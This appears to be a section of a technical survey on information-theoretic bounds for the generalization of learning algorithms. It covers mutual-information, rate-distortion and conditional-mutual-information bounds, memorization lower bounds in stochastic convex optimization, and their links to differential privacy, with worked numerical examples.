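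Large alphabets cause difficulties even in a pure classification task. With 1,000 possible symbols, 1,000 test samples and r = 2, the proof for Gutman's test lowers the threshold by 8.0 nats. GJS cannot exceed 1.9 nats at this r, even for distributions with no symbols in common, so the proof gives no guarantee at that sample size. Images and text have far more than 1,000 possible values, so a learner would first have to reduce them to a small number of categories.

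*Learning Channel Codes from Data* (2023) applies the meta-converse to an encoder and decoder trained on m samples from an unknown channel. It replaces the channel's true probabilities with frequencies from the training set, so the bound depends on m. This step requires the assumption that the code decodes correctly more often on the true channel than on the estimated one, by at least a stated margin.

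## Upper bounds built from the same quantities

Mutual information and rate-distortion functions also appear in upper bounds on the generalization gap. In these bounds, less information is better for the learner, because they measure how much the hypothesis reveals about the particular training set rather than about the unknown distribution.

### Information about the training set

The standard upper bound comes from Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*. For a fixed data distribution, let Zⁿ be a training set of n independent samples and h the learned hypothesis. Then

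|expected generalization gap| ≤ √(2σ² · I(Zⁿ; h)/n).

For any one hypothesis, the loss varies between samples, and its tails must be no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, σ = ½ always works.

Suppose a learner picks one of 1,000 classifiers after seeing 10,000 labeled samples. Under any selection rule, the choice has entropy at most ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, so I(Zⁿ; h) is at most 6.9. The expected gap is then at most √(6.9/20,000), or 1.9 percentage points. If the learner always picks the classifier with the fewest training errors, its expected excess error is also at most 1.9 points, because the lowest training error is on average no higher than the true error of the best classifier.

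The proof compares the real situation with one in which the hypothesis meets an independent dataset, where the expected gap is zero. I(Zⁿ; h) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two situations. If g is the expected gap in the real one, a standard inequality gives, for every λ,

I(Zⁿ; h) ≥ λg − λ²σ²/(2n).

Setting λ = ng/σ² gives I(Zⁿ; h) ≥ ng²/(2σ²), which rearranges to the bound. (The published proof applies the inequality to the training loss, whose tails can be too heavy when hypotheses differ in expected loss. Applying it to the gap avoids this.)

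The bound can be loose. If a learner reports the fraction of heads in 100 flips of a fair coin, its expected gap under squared loss is 0.005. The fraction carries 3.03 nats about the flips, which gives a bound of 0.12. *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (Bu, Zou and Veeravalli, 2019) instead uses the information that the hypothesis carries about each sample individually. That is about 0.005 nats per flip, which lowers the bound to 0.05.

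Uniform stability bounds the same gap without information theory. If swapping one training sample for a fresh one changes the loss on any input by at most s, then the expected gap is at most s. This is because, by symmetry, the average loss on a training sample equals the average loss on a fresh sample after it is swapped into the training set. For the coin, a swap changes the fraction of heads by at most 0.01 and the squared loss by at most 0.02, so the gap is at most 0.02.

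### Two kinds of information in one hypothesis

A prior on the unknown distribution θ makes it possible to compare the two kinds of information directly. Since h depends on θ only through the training set, the chain rule gives

I(Zⁿ; h) = I(θ; h) + I(Zⁿ; h | θ).

The first term is the information the hypothesis contains about the distribution, and the core inequality requires it to be at least R(D). The second is the information the hypothesis contains about the sample given θ, which is the mutual information in Xu and Raginsky's bound, averaged over the prior.

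Suppose a learner sees 100 flips of a coin with uniformly distributed bias and outputs the fraction of heads. Its output contains 4.6 nats of information about the record of flips, of which 1.9 are about the bias and 2.7 are about the randomness of the particular flips. Any learner that is as accurate needs at least 1.8 nats about the bias, so the 1.9 nats are close to the minimum.

| | Lower bounds | Upper bounds |
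|---|---|---|
| Quantity bounded | Error | Generalization gap |
| Information about | Unknown distribution | Training set, given the distribution |
| A good learner has | At least R(D) | As little as possible |
| Object compressed | Distribution | Hypothesis |

A learner that ignores its data, like the one that always answers 0.5, has zero information of both kinds. Its gap is zero, but its expected excess loss for the coin is at least 1/12, or 50 times that of the learner that reports the fraction of heads.

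Xu and Raginsky use the *Gibbs algorithm* to study the trade-off between a small gap and a small training loss. It picks each hypothesis with probability proportional to exp(−κ · training loss), multiplied by any initial preference. At κ = 0 the choice doesn't depend on the data, and at large κ the algorithm nearly always picks a hypothesis with the lowest training loss. With k hypotheses and no initial preference, its expected excess loss is at most (ln k)/κ + κ/(2n), where the second term bounds the gap. For 1,000 classifiers and 10,000 samples, this bound is smallest at κ ≈ 372, where each term is about 0.019. A smaller κ would lower the bound on the gap but raise the bound on the excess loss.

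### Compressing the hypothesis

I(Zⁿ; h) is infinite when a continuous hypothesis, such as the best estimate of a Gaussian mean, is an exact function of continuous data. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) points out that this makes Xu and Raginsky's bound useless. Yet nearly all the digits of such an estimate are irrelevant to its loss.

Sefidgaran, Gohari and colleagues (2022), in *Rate-Distortion Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Learning Algorithms*, remove the irrelevant digits by lossy compression. They consider a substitute hypothesis ĥ whose expected gap is within ε of the original's, and prove that

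|expected gap of h| ≤ √(2σ² · R(ε)/n) + ε.

Here R(ε) is the smallest I(Zⁿ; ĥ) among all such substitutes. It is a rate-distortion function, but its distortion is a change in the gap rather than an error. The learner keeps using h, and ĥ appears only in the proof. Setting ε = 0 and ĥ = h recovers Xu and Raginsky's bound.

Suppose the 100 numbers are standard Gaussian and the loss is the distance between their average and a new number, capped at 1. The average has a standard deviation of 0.1. Describing it with a typical error of 0.016 takes 1.84 nats, which contributes 0.096 to the bound. Using this approximate value instead of the exact one changes the loss by 0.013 on average, on both new data and training data, which adds at most 0.025. The bound is then 0.12, whereas the original bound was infinite. The true gap is about 0.003.

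(The published Gaussian example assumes that moving the hypothesis a distance r changes the loss by at most a multiple of r². Splitting the move into many small steps shows that such a loss can't depend on the hypothesis at all, so the gap there is zero.)

Sefidgaran and colleagues also prove a bound on the gap that holds with probability 1 − δ. Its rate is the largest needed for any joint distribution of datasets and hypotheses within divergence ln(1/δ) of the true one. Nobody can calculate this rate from a single dataset, because the true distribution is unknown.

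*Data-dependent Generalization Bounds via Variable-Size Compressibility* (Sefidgaran and Zaidi, 2023) lets the rate vary with the particular dataset and hypothesis, so the bound is smaller for a run that returns an easily compressed hypothesis. Its framework includes several earlier bounds as special cases, among them *PAC-Bayes* bounds, which depend on how far the learner's distribution over hypotheses moves from one fixed before training. *Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning via Data-Dependent Gaussian Mixture Priors* (2025) uses lossy compression for networks that encode each input deterministically, because lossless bounds can be vacuous for them.

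### How much accurate learners retain

If accurate learners could always keep I(Zⁿ; h) small, these upper bounds might come close to the lower bounds on error. Researchers have tested whether they can in *stochastic convex optimization*. There, a hypothesis is a vector w of length at most 1 in d dimensions, and each sample z defines a convex loss that changes at a bounded rate with w. Methods such as stochastic gradient descent reach excess loss ε with about 1/ε² samples, regardless of d.

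Livni (2023), in *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds*, proves that the mutual information I(Zⁿ; h) between the sample and the learner's output depends on the dimension d. For every learner that achieves excess loss ε from n samples, there is a distribution for which I(Zⁿ; h) is at least of order d/(ε⁵n⁶), up to logarithmic factors. The proof uses squared distance as the loss and gives each coordinate of the data its own unknown bias. To estimate a bias, the learner's output must correlate with the samples in that coordinate. This correlation requires information, and the contributions add up over the coordinates. The constant in the proof is about 10⁻²⁹, so the theorem shows growth with d but gives no useful numerical bound.

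With enough dimensions, Xu and Raginsky's bound with a fixed σ therefore exceeds any possible generalization gap, even for a learner with small error. This depends on setting σ from the full range of the loss. The coordinates in Livni's construction are independent, so the loss of a fixed hypothesis varies by only about 1/√d. With σ that small, the bound is of order 1/√n for a learner whose output carries about d nats of information about the samples. But if half the samples are blank, the loss varies a lot between blank and ordinary samples, so σ and the bound are large again.

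A large I(Zⁿ; h) could also come from one memorized sample, since a single sample can hold d bits. *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) rules this out using *conditional mutual information* (CMI), a measure due to Steinke and Zakynthinou. For each of n pairs of samples, a fair coin flip determines which member enters the training set. CMI is the information the hypothesis gives about these flips to someone who knows all 2n samples. It can't exceed n bits, and for losses between 0 and 1 the expected gap is at most √(2 · CMI/n).

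The CMI can be large even when the gap is small. Suppose a learner returns the average of 100 samples, each a vector with 1,000,000 coordinates that are 0.001 or −0.001 with equal probability. The inner product of this average with a training sample is about 0.01, while with a fresh sample it is typically about 0.0001 in absolute value. Anyone holding a sample can therefore tell whether the learner trained on it, so the CMI is the full 100 bits. The CMI bound then exceeds the range of the loss, although the gap under squared distance is only 0.02.

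Attias and colleagues show that no learner can avoid this in the worst case. For every learner with excess loss ε, some high-dimensional distribution forces the CMI to be at least of order 1/ε². If the learner uses the optimal number of samples, the CMI is then at least a constant fraction of n. This settles Livni's question of whether a CMI below √n was compatible with the optimal error. An adversary can also identify a constant fraction of the training samples while rarely mistaking a fresh sample for one of them. For strongly convex losses, both the CMI and the optimal sample size are of order 1/ε, so the bound fails there too.

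In these problems, the CMI bound stays constant while the true error shrinks, so better lower bounds on error can't reach it. Stability arguments do give the right rate. The results also show that a large I(Zⁿ; h) does not by itself indicate overfitting, which is another reason to be cautious about interpreting similar terms in Sugiyama and Uchida's bound as signs of overfitting.

Lossy compression fixes the CMI bound on the gap. *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* (Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi, 2025) projects the hypothesis onto a few random directions and adds noise before measuring its CMI. For the linear loss −w·z that Attias and colleagues use, this method bounds the gap by 8/√n for every learner, distribution and dimension. A direct argument gives 1/√n, since the gap is at most the distance between the sample average and the true mean.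 The result shows that CMI can explain the small gap, but it doesn't improve on what was known about this problem.

Sefidgaran and colleagues also show that the compressed hypothesis has nearly the same expected gap and that an adversary cannot reliably identify the training samples from it. They conclude that memorization is not necessary for good generalization. However, the compressed vector can be far longer than 1, which the theorem of Attias and colleagues does not allow. Zero-mean noise of any length leaves the expected loss unchanged if the loss is linear, but adds its expected squared length if the loss is squared distance. In the example with 100 samples, hiding an inner product of 0.01 takes noise of about 0.01 in each coordinate, so the noise vector has length 10 and adds 100 to the loss.

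*Differential privacy* guarantees that no single sample noticeably affects a learner's output. *On the Dichotomy Between Privacy and Traceability in ℓₚ Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Voitovych, Haghifam and colleagues, 2025) shows that some learners can match the best error achievable under this guarantee while leaving no training sample identifiable. If the error must be smaller than that by a logarithmic factor, then for the usual Euclidean distance and some others, there are problems where every sample-efficient learner must memorize, revealing a constant fraction of its samples.

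*Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) shows that, in simple classification problems with d-dimensional examples, an accurate learner given a constant number of examples must memorize on the order of d bits about them. This requirement falls as the number of examples grows, and simple algorithms match it up to logarithmic factors.

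In PAC classification, upper and lower bounds can nearly match. Voitovych and colleagues prove that a class of VC dimension d_vc can be learned with at most about d_vc · log²n of the n training samples identifiable, a small fraction when n is large. For noiseless labels, CMI bounds also give worst-case error rates close to the lower bound of order d_vc/n.
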